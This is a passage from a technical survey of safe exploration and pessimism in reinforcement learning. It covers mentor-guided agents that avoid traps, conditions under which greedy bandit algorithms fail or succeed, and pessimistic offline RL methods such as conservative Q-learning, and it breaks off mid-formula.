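The theorem covers any event, including destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recognisable, recurring situation offers a plan with at least some fixed chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

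They call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. A chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing, but they argue that an agent in the physical world would have to lose much of its freedom to act, like a patient whose hospital doesn't allow pens. The word seems too strong for some cases. An agent that kept adding backups, so that any plan's chance of destroying it shrank towards zero, would meet the definition without being crippled.

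A weakly optimal agent has to do well only on average, so it can neglect situations that take up a vanishing share of its steps. For this agent, the lemma covers only situations that recur at a positive share of all steps, and under the theorem an event either happens or stops being accessible that often. If a cliff edge came within reach only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a weakly optimal agent might never step over it. But Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all try everything, even in environments that contain a heaven.

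### When is it reasonable to stop exploring?

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. At some point it may calculate that another trial isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. It bothered him that he might constantly be missing a huge opportunity, but he thought it unlikely that he could fly and never jumped, whereas a strongly optimal agent would have to.

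The child and the dogmatic agent both expect disaster from an action, and both avoid the only direct test. But the child has seen cups and balls fall, and the regularity that explains those falls implies that he would fall too. The dogmatic agent has no such evidence, and its odds in favour of hell come only from its prior.

An agent can't easily make this distinction itself, because its posterior contains a single probability for the trap, whatever produced it. If someone else takes the feared action and comes to no harm, that evidence refutes the dogma at no risk to the agent. Cohen and colleagues compare this need for outside help to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, and the child should grow up with beliefs good enough to tell which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

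### Mentee

Their own agent, Mentee, learns from a mentor, who may be a person or a program that its designers trust. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs or lets the mentor act in its place. It is uncertain about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it estimates how much it would learn about the two from m steps of mentoring. It defers with probability

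**Σ 1/[m²(m + 1)] · min{1, (η/m) · expected information gain}**

As in Inq's rule, the sum runs over all lengths m and over starting points up to m − 1 steps ago, and η is a constant. The weights add up to 1, so Mentee almost always defers while it has a lot to learn and rarely once it has little. The main difference is that Inq carries out the most informative plan itself.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and its value is, in the long run, at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds, as for Inq, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Once the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice if its own plans earned less. The proofs assume that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its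 horizon doesn't keep growing. They give no rate of convergence. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, since it can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if its model generalises badly.

The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each tile had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The agents initially believed that each tile was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They planned six steps ahead and simulated 1,200 futures for each decision.

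Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. It deferred on about 6.7% of steps, while the three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison left out AIXI, which would have been a useful baseline. Under the agents' prior, an untested tile was as likely to carry a penalty of 30 per step forever as to give a reward of 0.75, so AIXI would probably have stayed on tiles it knew, avoiding the traps but missing the dispensers.

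### An advisor who is sometimes right

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved a regret bound for a narrower class of environments. The agent has a finite list of possible MDPs, each with finitely many states and actions, and can delegate any step to an advisor. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. In a bandit, which has no traps, an advisor who picks arms at random meets both conditions.

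The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling in which each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never does anything unsafe. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

Suppose the second arm is either hell or the best arm. The advisor never pulls it if it is hell, and pulls it with a probability of at least 0.1 on each delegated step if it is the best arm. One pull by the advisor proves that the arm is safe. If the advisor goes 44 delegated steps without pulling it, the odds that it is the best arm fall by a factor of at least 100. The agent can learn from the advisor's choices whether the arm is hell, without either of them pulling it if it is.

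The regret is measured against the optimal policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than a mediocre advisor. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step shrinks like (1 − γ)^¼, and the number of delegated steps grows like (1 − γ)^−¼. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore cuts the average regret per step to a tenth and multiplies the number of delegated steps by ten.

The bound also grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, so even if all other factors were 1, the bound would be informative only for horizons of more than a trillion steps. Kosoy's theorem also assumes a uniform prior. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so with a dogmatic prior it could discard the true hypothesis at the start.

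### Pessimism with a way out

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) returned to general environments and also tried to make the agent's own choices safe. Their agent keeps the most probable environments until their combined posterior probability reaches β, then picks the policy whose worst value among these environments is highest.

Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it too has a mentor. At each step, it samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value under that sampled pair exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove the same two guarantees for this agent as for Mentee, and a third about events that have never happened before.

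Let E be such an event, for example the first pull of the second arm. Let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is the prior weight of this environment, the probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

**1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).**

This is almost the dogmatic prior again, since no evidence can count against μ_E until E happens. But here hell only has to be among the environments that the agent still considers, even if it is unlikely. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999.

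The agent's designers don't have to describe E or know that it is dangerous, as long as a program in the agent's class could recognise it. The agent avoids harmless events in the same way, but the mentor can show it that they are safe. Once the mentor has pulled the second arm and received a reward of 0.9, the agent drops μ_E and may pull the arm itself.

Suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it doesn't simply copy the mentor.

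Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent similarly cautious by changing the rewards it considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it could gain little and lose a great deal by trying anything new. In this respect it resembles an agent in the heaven that the earlier theorem excluded.

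If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,999, a probability of 0.1% lowers this limit to −1, at which point a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for stretches that slowly lengthen. At γ = 0.9, these random stretches take up about 19% of the agent's time around step one million and 0.5% around step one trillion.

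The performance guarantee compares the agent with its best mentor from the agent's current position, so it can still hold after the agent has fallen into a trap. A second theorem covers traps. If a program of K bits can recognise an event, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C, the agent's own choices never bring about the event before a mentor does. Adding 20 bits to K multiplies the required L by about a million.

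### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Posteriors over large classes of environments are hard or impossible to compute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe an agent that doesn't use them. It plans an action, then asks the mentor for help when the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. This works only if an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually call for the same response as a 3.1 mm spot.

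The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it aims to maximise the product of these chances over all rounds. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. The total added risk therefore has to go to zero, and a low average risk is not enough.

In general, this is impossible unless the agent constantly asks the mentor questions. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the others. A wrong action adds a risk of at most one in 20,000. If the agent asks in only a few sections and guesses in the rest, its chance of surviving a million rounds is about one in 270,000, although the mentor would certainly survive.

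The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as "operate if the spot is larger than some size". Plaut and colleagues prove that in this case, under standard conditions on the inputs, both the added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to earning reward in MDPs with permanent traps and infinitely many states. It measures regret by comparing the agent and the mentor on separate runs from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1, though the agent would still count as asymptotically optimal.

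The number of questions grows quickly with n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving constants aside, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if n = 1 and 530,000 if n = 10. With ten dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to a tenth only after 10²² steps. The agent must also measure the similarity between states without error, which no current method can do reliably.

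| Agent | What the helper must do | Requests for help | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Explore safely | Probability goes to 0, no rate | At least the mentor's value in the long run |
| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | Order (1 − γ)^−¼ | Regret per step of order (1 − γ)^¼ against the optimal policy |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Avoid the feared events | Probability goes to 0, no rate | As for Mentee, and probably no unprecedented event without the mentor |
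| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Avoid the feared events | Order T^(2/3) ln T | Clearly worse than the best mentor on fewer than about T^(2/3) steps |
| Avoiding catastrophe (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | Be almost always safe | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Added risk of about T^(−1/(2n+1)) |
| Earning reward (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | Follow a fixed policy from a learnable class | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Regret of about the same order against the mentor |

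An agent without a mentor can still be cautious by declining to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent that can always take a safe reward of 0 instead of acting. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would yield more than 0, and sublinear regret is impossible.

### What the mentor never tries

A mentor can pass on a dogma. Suppose the mentor in the two-arm example always pulls the first arm, for a reward of 0.3. Mentee soon learns this policy, expects no further information from the mentor and almost stops deferring to it. If Mentee's own prior is dogmatic, it also stays on the first arm. Both of its guarantees still hold, but it forgoes 0.6 in reward per step forever. The other agents that are judged against a mentor can fail in the same way.

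Kosoy's second condition rules out such a mentor, because it requires the advisor to have some chance of choosing the optimal action in every state. This is easy to meet if many people already know the best action, but very hard if nobody does, since a surgeon, for example, can't occasionally perform a better operation that no one has invented.

Agents can still outdo their mentors by choosing better among the mentors' actions, as the coin example and the grid experiment show. Going beyond those actions is harder, especially for a pessimistic agent, which treats novelty itself as a danger. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent rules out some harmless new actions, and that it can also be prevented from achieving results that its mentors can't. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if someone can establish that these are safe. This may be hard to establish even when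 a mentor has a perfect record, because each mentor takes over in a situation that other policies have helped to create.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. This makes the mentor safer to learn from, but unfamiliarity can also keep the mentor from sequences that would earn far more reward.

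## 2017 to 2026: when an agent that never explores succeeds or fails

A greedy agent needs no mentor or exploration rule, and it learns only from the actions it prefers. Many real systems are greedy because exploring would burden the people they serve. An online shop, for example, can't make customers buy an unpopular product for the benefit of later customers.

The pricing example with two demand curves had already shown that greedy choice can fail. Between 2017 and 2026, researchers worked out how often it fails in general and when it succeeds.

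### Failure with a correct prior

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a series of customers who choose between two products. Each customer reads all earlier reviews, buys once and leaves a review. Experimenting would benefit only later customers, so nobody has a reason to do it. Together, the customers therefore act like a single greedy agent in a two-armed bandit.

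Suppose this agent is Bayesian and the arms' true means are drawn from its prior. Then the probability that it never tries the second arm is at least the gap between the two prior means. Banihashem and colleagues credit the short proof to Mark Sellke. To prove the result for prior means of 0.6 and 0.5, let Z be the agent's current estimate for the first arm minus its estimate for the second.

1. Z starts at 0.1. Under Bayes' rule, the expected value of Z after the next observation equals its present value. A process with this property is called a martingale.
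2. Stop the process just before the agent first pulls the second arm, or after T rounds if it hasn't done so by then. Stopping a martingale by a rule that uses only past observations and has a fixed time limit doesn't change its average. Z therefore still averages 0.1 at the stopping point.
3. The agent pulls the second arm only if Z is 0 or less, so the runs in which it does so add nothing positive to this average.
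4. The other runs must supply the whole 0.1. Since Z can't exceed 1, they must have a probability of at least 0.1.

This holds for every T, so there is at least a 10% chance that the agent never tries the second arm. If the prior treats the arms as independent, the bound doubles, because the estimate for the second arm stays at 0.5 until the agent tries it and Z therefore can't exceed 0.5.

The actual probability can be higher still. If the prior for the first arm is Beta(3, 2), which has a mean of 0.6, the agent switches once the first arm's failures outnumber its successes. The probability that the agent never switches is 37.5%.

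The agent is often right to stay with the first arm, because an arm whose rewards never lead it to switch is usually good. If the second arm's mean is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the second arm is better in 23% of the runs in which the agent never tries it. Averaged over the prior, these runs add 0.0125 per round to the agent's regret, or 12,500 over a million rounds. Banihashem and colleagues prove that expected regret grows linearly whenever the arms' prior means differ and the prior's density is above some positive constant everywhere.

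The prior is correct here, so the failure, unlike that of Rothschild's seller, comes entirely from giving information no value.

### Narrow confidence intervals, pessimists and optimists

Banihashem and colleagues also consider customers without priors. Each arm starts with N₀ reviews, and its true mean is fixed. A customer may estimate an arm's value as any number within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is the arm's number of reviews and η is a constant. With η = 0, the customers are greedy. Larger values of η allow moderate optimism, moderate pessimism or a mixture of the two.

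For every constant η, all customers choose the worse arm with positive probability. This probability falls exponentially as η grows but doesn't depend on the number of customers, so regret is linear. UCB1 avoids this because its bonus in effect lets η grow over time. The result also covers greedy Bayesian customers with fixed Beta priors, even if those priors are unrelated to the truth.

For greedy customers, the probability of failure is at least of order 1/√N₀ if the arms' means differ by less than about 1/√N₀. This happens if the better arm's initial average is somewhat low and the worse arm's average stays above it from then on. An older argument relied on a much less likely event, in which the better arm fails in every initial trial. With 100 initial reviews and a true mean of 0.55, the chance of that is about 2 in 10³⁵, while 1/√100 is 0.1.

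Pessimism doesn't help. If all customers score arms by the lower end of the interval, they neglect the better arm with at least the same order of probability as under greedy choice, however pessimistic they are. This is because pessimism favours the familiar arm. With η = 1, the penalty is 0.1 for an arm with 100 reviews and 0.01 for one with 10,000, so the arm with more reviews gains an advantage of 0.09.

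A few optimists can correct this. Suppose each customer is optimistic with probability q, independently of the others. Leaving out constants and a factor that depends on the gap Δ, regret over T rounds is then at most about

**T·e^(−η) + η/(qΔ).**

If only 5% of customers are optimists, the second term is 20 times as large as if all were, but the first term doesn't change. With η proportional to ln T, regret grows only logarithmically. The optimists keep buying the neglected product until it has enough reviews to convince everyone else.

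Exploring for a fixed period is less effective than keeping a permanent minority of optimists. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed, finite exploration schedule, an agent that is greedy afterwards has linear regret in some bandit. For example, suppose a news site shows two headlines, with click rates of 10% and 6%, ten times each, and from then on shows whichever has the higher average. There is a 16% chance that the better headline gets no clicks in the trial and the worse one gets at least one. The site then shows the worse headline forever, because its average stays above 0 while the better headline's stays at 0.

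### Decoys

In all these failures, playing one arm gives no information about the others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, allow any finite list of possible reward functions, each giving the mean reward of every arm. The agent knows that the true function is on the list. In each round, it finds the function that fits its data with the smallest total squared error and plays the best arm under that function.

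Suppose the true mean rewards of two arms are (0.5, 0.8) and the only other function on the list is (0.5, 0.2). The false function ranks the first arm best and correctly gives its mean reward as 0.5. An agent that believes this function plays the first arm, and no reward from that arm can refute the belief. Slivkins and colleagues call a function a decoy if its best arm is not truly the best but it gives the correct mean reward for that arm.

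Suppose a greedy agent starts with one sample of each arm, and rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the second arm's sample is below 0.5, the decoy fits better, and the agent plays the first arm forever. This has a 38% probability, and an agent that draws a higher sample from the second arm can still get stuck on the first arm later.

If the true reward function is (0.5, 0.2) instead, the function (0.5, 0.8) is not a decoy, because an agent with that belief plays the second arm, sees rewards averaging 0.2 and corrects the mistake.

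A problem without decoys is called self-identifiable. In such a problem, an agent that knows the exact mean of a suboptimal arm can deduce from the list that the arm is suboptimal. Suppose the agent knows that the two means add up to 1.3. This rules out the decoy, whose means add up to 0.7. If the agent plays the first arm and learns that its mean is 0.5, it can work out that the second arm's mean is 0.8 without playing it. Knowing that the best arm has a mean of 0.8 would also be enough, because the agent could then tell that the first arm, with a mean of 0.5, isn't the best.

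### Why decoys decide the outcome

Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice succeeds if the true function has no decoy and fails otherwise. Success means that regret grows more slowly than time for any initial data, and failure means that it grows linearly for some initial data, which can be as little as one sample per arm. Let K be the number of arms. For any function on the list, let Γ be its smallest nonzero difference from another function on the list, on any arm.

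The proof of success considers a suboptimal arm that the agent has played many times.

1. The arm's average reward is then within Γ/2 of its true mean, with high probability.
2. A function that is wrong about this arm is wrong by at least Γ, so after enough plays it has a larger total error than the truth.
3. The best-fitting function must therefore be right about the arm. Since there is no decoy, the arm is not the best one under that function, and the agent doesn't play it.

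Regret is therefore at most of order (K/Γ)² ln t after t rounds, apart from what the agent loses while collecting its initial data.

The proof of failure combines two independent events. First, the initial sample of every arm except the decoy's best one falls within Γ/2 of the decoy's prediction. Second, the average reward of the decoy's best arm stays within Γ/2 of its true mean forever. If both occur, the decoy always fits best, so the agent never collects the data that would refute it.

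The theorem determines whether losses grow linearly or more slowly, but gives little idea of their size. The lower bound on the probability of failure is exponentially small in K/Γ², which is 1,000 for ten arms and Γ = 0.1. In the successful case, (K/Γ)² is 10,000 for the same values.

When greedy choice succeeds, it is mostly because the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues show that when a problem has no decoys, regret grows more slowly than time for greedy choice and also for any algorithm that stops playing an arm once the data establish its mean and show that it is suboptimal.

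A decoy resembles the hell hypothesis behind the dogmatic prior, since both fit everything the agent sees while it follows one policy. But Leike and Hutter designed the hell hypothesis to deter the agent from leaving that policy, whereas a decoy can be an ordinary hypothesis from a reasonable list that looks likely because of an unlucky sample.

A decoy also only has to make an action look slightly worse, not disastrous, for a greedy agent to avoid it. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 would test the second arm in the example if it gave the true hypothesis a probability above 9% and could identify it in one trial.

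The theorem extends to problems with states if they divide into episodes. The agent then picks the model that makes its data most probable and follows that model's best policy. A decoy is a model that correctly predicts everything the agent would observe while following that model's best policy, even though a better policy exists. This version requires a finite list of models that all give nonzero probability to the same observations. The permanent hell model doesn't qualify, because it rules out positive rewards that other models allow.

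### Which problems have decoys?

Decoys are common when the rewards of a bandit's arms are related in standard ways, such as by a linear formula. Suppose a machine has two switches, each set to +1 or −1, and the reward is 0.6 times the first setting plus 0.3 times the second. The best setting, (+1, +1), gives 0.9, while (+1, −1) gives 0.3. An agent that believes the weights are 0.2 and −0.1 expects only 0.1 from (+1, +1) and 0.3 from (+1, −1), so it chooses (+1, −1). Because the reward matches its expectation, it can leave the second switch in the wrong position forever. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear problems of this kind, with two or more switches, have decoys.

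The same is true if rewards follow a curve with a single peak. Suppose arms are numbers between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and arm a pays 0.5 − (a − 0.6)². A curve of the same shape that peaks at 0.5 with a value of 0.49 is a decoy, because arm 0.5 also pays 0.49 under the true curve. If the agent gets stuck there, its regret grows linearly, but it loses only 0.01 per round, which many users wouldn't notice.

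An agent that never explores is more likely to succeed in contextual bandits, where it sees some information before each choice. Suppose a site recommends films, and a viewer's enjoyment is a weighted sum of a film's shares of comedy and action. If enjoyment averages 0.4 for pure comedies, the weight of comedy is 0.4. If it averages 0.5 for films that are half comedy and half action, the weight of action is 0.6. The site can then predict that enjoyment will average 0.6 for pure action films without having shown one.

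Slivkins and colleagues prove that this linear setting has no decoys if each option's features vary enough from round to round, independently of the other options. The agent's rewards then determine all the weights, whatever policy it follows. This helps to explain earlier results by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (working paper, 2017) and Sampath Kannan and colleagues (2018). In one version, every feature includes added random noise with standard deviation σ, and greedy regret over T rounds is at most of order √T/σ, up to logarithmic factors, so greater variety in the contexts lowers the bound.

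Variety isn't enough if one option has a feature that no other option shares. If only one film on the site has subtitles, the agent can't learn from the other films how viewers feel about subtitles, so a decoy can assign subtitles a large negative weight. Variety also isn't enough if the agent knows only that similar options in similar contexts pay similar amounts. Almost all problems of this kind have decoys, because the agent can learn little from one reward about the rewards for very different options or contexts.

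Greedy choice can also do well when there are many good arms. According to Slivkins and colleagues, Mohsen Bayati and colleagues (2020) and Matthieu Jedor and colleagues (2021) found regret that grows more slowly than T in several such cases. In one case, there are many more than √T arms, with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 such arms, about ten have means above 0.99, so an agent that gives up on the best arm after a few failures loses little if it ends up with another of those ten.

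### Optimistic greedy choice over a limited time

Linear regret may not matter if the problem ends soon enough. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy agent that scores each arm by

**(S + α)/(N + β),**

where S is the number of successes, N is the number of pulls, and α and β are imaginary successes and trials added at the start. If α is large compared with β, every arm looks excellent until the agent has tried it many times. This is the reverse of the pessimistic prior Beta(1, 10), which starts with too many failures.

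Regret then has two parts. The agent sometimes settles on a worse arm, which costs it something in every later round, and it spends some time on worse arms before it gives them up. For two arms with means p₁ > p₂ and β = 0, the formula for large α and a small gap puts the probability of settling on the worse arm at

**½·exp[−2α(p₁ − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))].**

The cost of the initial trials is about α. With means of 0.55 and 0.45 and 10,000 rounds, this gives the following estimates:

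| Imaginary successes, α | Chance of settling on the worse arm | Loss from settling | Loss from trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9% | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.88% | 8.8 | 5 | 13.8 |
| 7.4 | 0.13% | 1.3 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.015% | 0.15 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 0.000005% | almost 0 | 20 | 20 |

More optimism makes a permanent mistake exponentially rarer, while the regret from trials grows only in proportion to α. The best α therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If α stays at 7.4, regret still grows linearly in the long run, but only by about 0.00013 per round on average. This loss is too small to notice after 10,000 rounds but comes to about 126,000 after a billion.

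The best α in the table depends on the number of rounds and on the arms' means, which the agent doesn't know in practice. Zhou and colleagues give rules for choosing α and β without this knowledge. In their simulations, the tuned greedy agents matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods. These results support greedy choice only with a well-chosen amount of optimism, which serves the same purpose as an exploration bonus.

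### Greedy choice on 500 datasets

The largest comparison on real data came before the general theorems. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) turned more than 500 supervised learning datasets into contextual bandits in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*. For example, in a dataset of labelled images, the image is the context and the possible labels are the actions. The program picks a label and is told only whether it was right, although the dataset contains the correct answer.

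An optimistic method called RegCB did best overall. The greedy method came a close second and often beat algorithms that explore deliberately. Several of the more cautious algorithms explored too much and did poorly on easy datasets. But on some datasets, both RegCB and the greedy method explored too little, and a more cautious algorithm, Cover-NU, did clearly better.

These tests suit greedy choice in some ways. The contexts vary from one example to the next, and the programs used linear models, much as in the theoretical cases where greedy choice succeeds. A program's actions don't affect later examples, so a mistake never leads to a trap.

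How a designer encodes the losses may matter too, as it does for the initial values in Q-learning. Bietti and colleagues compared encodings that give the best and worst outcomes losses of 0 and 1 with encodings that give them losses of −1 and 0. If a model's predictions start at zero, a greedy agent starts out optimistic under the first encoding and pessimistic under the second.

Greedy choice also makes a program's records less useful for evaluating other policies, a drawback that such scores don't measure. An analyst can use the records to estimate how a different policy would have done only if the program sometimes took the actions that policy recommends. Bietti and colleagues warn that records from the greedy method and RegCB are unsuitable for such estimates.

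### Agents who plan a few steps ahead

Real customers often make several choices in a row, which gives them some reason to experiment. Someone using an AI image generator, for example, may try several prompts and keep the best result. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether such small experiments together provide enough exploration.

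In their model, each person knows the results of everyone before them and makes an optimal plan for m choices between two arms. People can skip a round, and each pull has a small cost. They may care about the sum of their rewards, the best one, the worst one or some other combination that treats all rounds alike. For every fixed m and any independent Beta priors with different means, people have a positive probability of abandoning the better arm after a limited number of pulls. If the cost of a pull is low enough, expected regret grows linearly, even though the priors are correct.

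After early failures, a person with m choices may not try an arm again, because even an unbroken run of successes might not raise its estimated success rate above the usual arm's. Suppose the usual arm is known to succeed 60% of the time, and people start with a uniform prior on the other arm, which in fact succeeds 80% of the time. If that arm fails the first two times, the belief about it becomes Beta(1, 3). A person with three choices could see at most two successes before the last choice, which would raise the estimate only to 3/6. That is still below 0.6, so the person doesn't try the arm. The next person has the same information and makes the same decision.

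Two failures in a row have a probability of 4%. If each person has ten choices, it takes six initial failures, which have a probability of about 1 in 16,000. Longer episodes therefore make this kind of failure much rarer, but still possible. The general lower bound also falls exponentially with m, but it is still an open question how the true probability of failure depends on m.

The small cost per pull can affect whether people keep exploring. Suppose they care only about their best result and can't skip rounds. After one success, they have no reason to prefer either arm, so if they break ties at random, they keep testing both and eventually learn which is better. If they can skip rounds and each pull costs even a little, they stop pulling after the first success, which ends the exploration.

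## 2019 to 2026: pessimism that helps when the data are fixed

Unlike the agents in the previous section, an agent in offline reinforcement learning can't try the options it neglects. It has to choose a policy using a fixed dataset of actions and results that other people or programs produced. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but can't let a program experiment on its patients. Because the dataset will never grow, pessimism about rarely tried actions can't prevent any learning, and it protects the agent from trusting a lucky result.

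### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

Suppose the records contain 1,000 trials of option A, with an average reward of 0.6, and one trial of option B, which gave a reward of 1. A greedy agent chooses B. If B gives a reward of 1 only 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, the agent earns 0.3 less per step on average than it would by choosing A.

More options make this worse. If the records contain one trial each of 20 such options, the chance that at least one of them paid 1 is 99.9%, so a greedy agent almost always prefers a bad option to A. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call the cause a spurious correlation. Each option's average is correct in expectation, but the agent uses the same data to estimate the options and to choose among them, so it tends to choose options whose averages are too high by chance.

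In tasks with many steps, the errors also spread. Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state, so one overrated action raises the estimates for all the actions that lead to it. An offline agent can't correct the error by trying the action. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compares methods on records of a simulated running robot, using a scale on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. A standard online algorithm trained on mediocre runs scored −4.3, while imitating the recorded actions scored 36.1.

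In 2019 Scott Fujimoto and colleagues trained two identical programs on the same stream of experience, but let only one of them choose the actions. The passive program generally failed to learn, even though the same data were sufficient for the active one. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reproduced this on 57 Atari games. The two programs gave similar values to the actions the active one usually took, but their values for other actions were less similar. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average.

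### Scoring by a lower bound

A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin of error from each average and chooses the option with the highest result. With K options, Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

**x̄ − √(ln(K/δ)/(2n))**

where x̄ is an option's average reward and n is its number of trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, every option's true mean is above its bound. For two options and δ = 0.05, A scores 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56 and B scores 1 − 1.36 = −0.36, so the agent chooses A. B would need ten successes in ten trials to overtake it.

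Jin and colleagues extend this idea to tasks with H steps in a method called pessimistic value iteration. Starting from the last step h = H and working backwards, the agent computes

**Q̂ₕ(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γₕ(s, a)**

and picks the action with the highest Q̂ in each state. The penalty Γ has to be at least as large as the error in the rest of the formula, for all states and actions at once, with high probability. When the agent can keep a separate count for every state and action, a suitable penalty shrinks like 1/√n, as *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sets it, so a hundred times as many visits make it ten times smaller. It works like UCB1's exploration bonus with the sign reversed.

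The guarantee is that, with the same high probability, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most

**2 Σ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],**

where the sum runs over all steps and the expectation follows the path of the optimal policy. With a single step, the proof is short. The chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound, which is at most 2Γ below the best option's true mean. So if A is the best option, the agent loses at most 0.09. If B is the best, the limit is 2.7, which is no guarantee at all when rewards can't exceed 1.

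The records therefore need to cover only the optimal policy well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with guarantees for methods without pessimism, which require good coverage of every policy the agent might consider.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules for bandits all have nearly the best possible worst-case loss, so pessimism isn't the only defensible rule even when the data are fixed. In particular cases, though, pessimism does well if the records cover at least one good option thoroughly, and optimism does best if they cover all the bad options and leave out the good ones.

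The second situation is rarer. Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one trial each. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism for at least 251 of the 252 ways to choose the five. With two options, the formula shows this for only half of the cases. Pessimism probably has a larger advantage with real records, because the people who produced them were usually trying to choose well.

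### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network can't keep a separate count for every state it might meet, so exact penalties are hard to calculate. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, instead trains the network to minimise

**α·(E_policy[Q] − E_data[Q]) + ½·E_data[(Q − target)²].**

The squared term is the usual one in Q-learning, where the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The term in brackets lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the records. The constant α sets the weight of the bracketed term.

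With only one state, the solution is

Q(a) = x̄(a) − α[π(a)/β(a) − 1],

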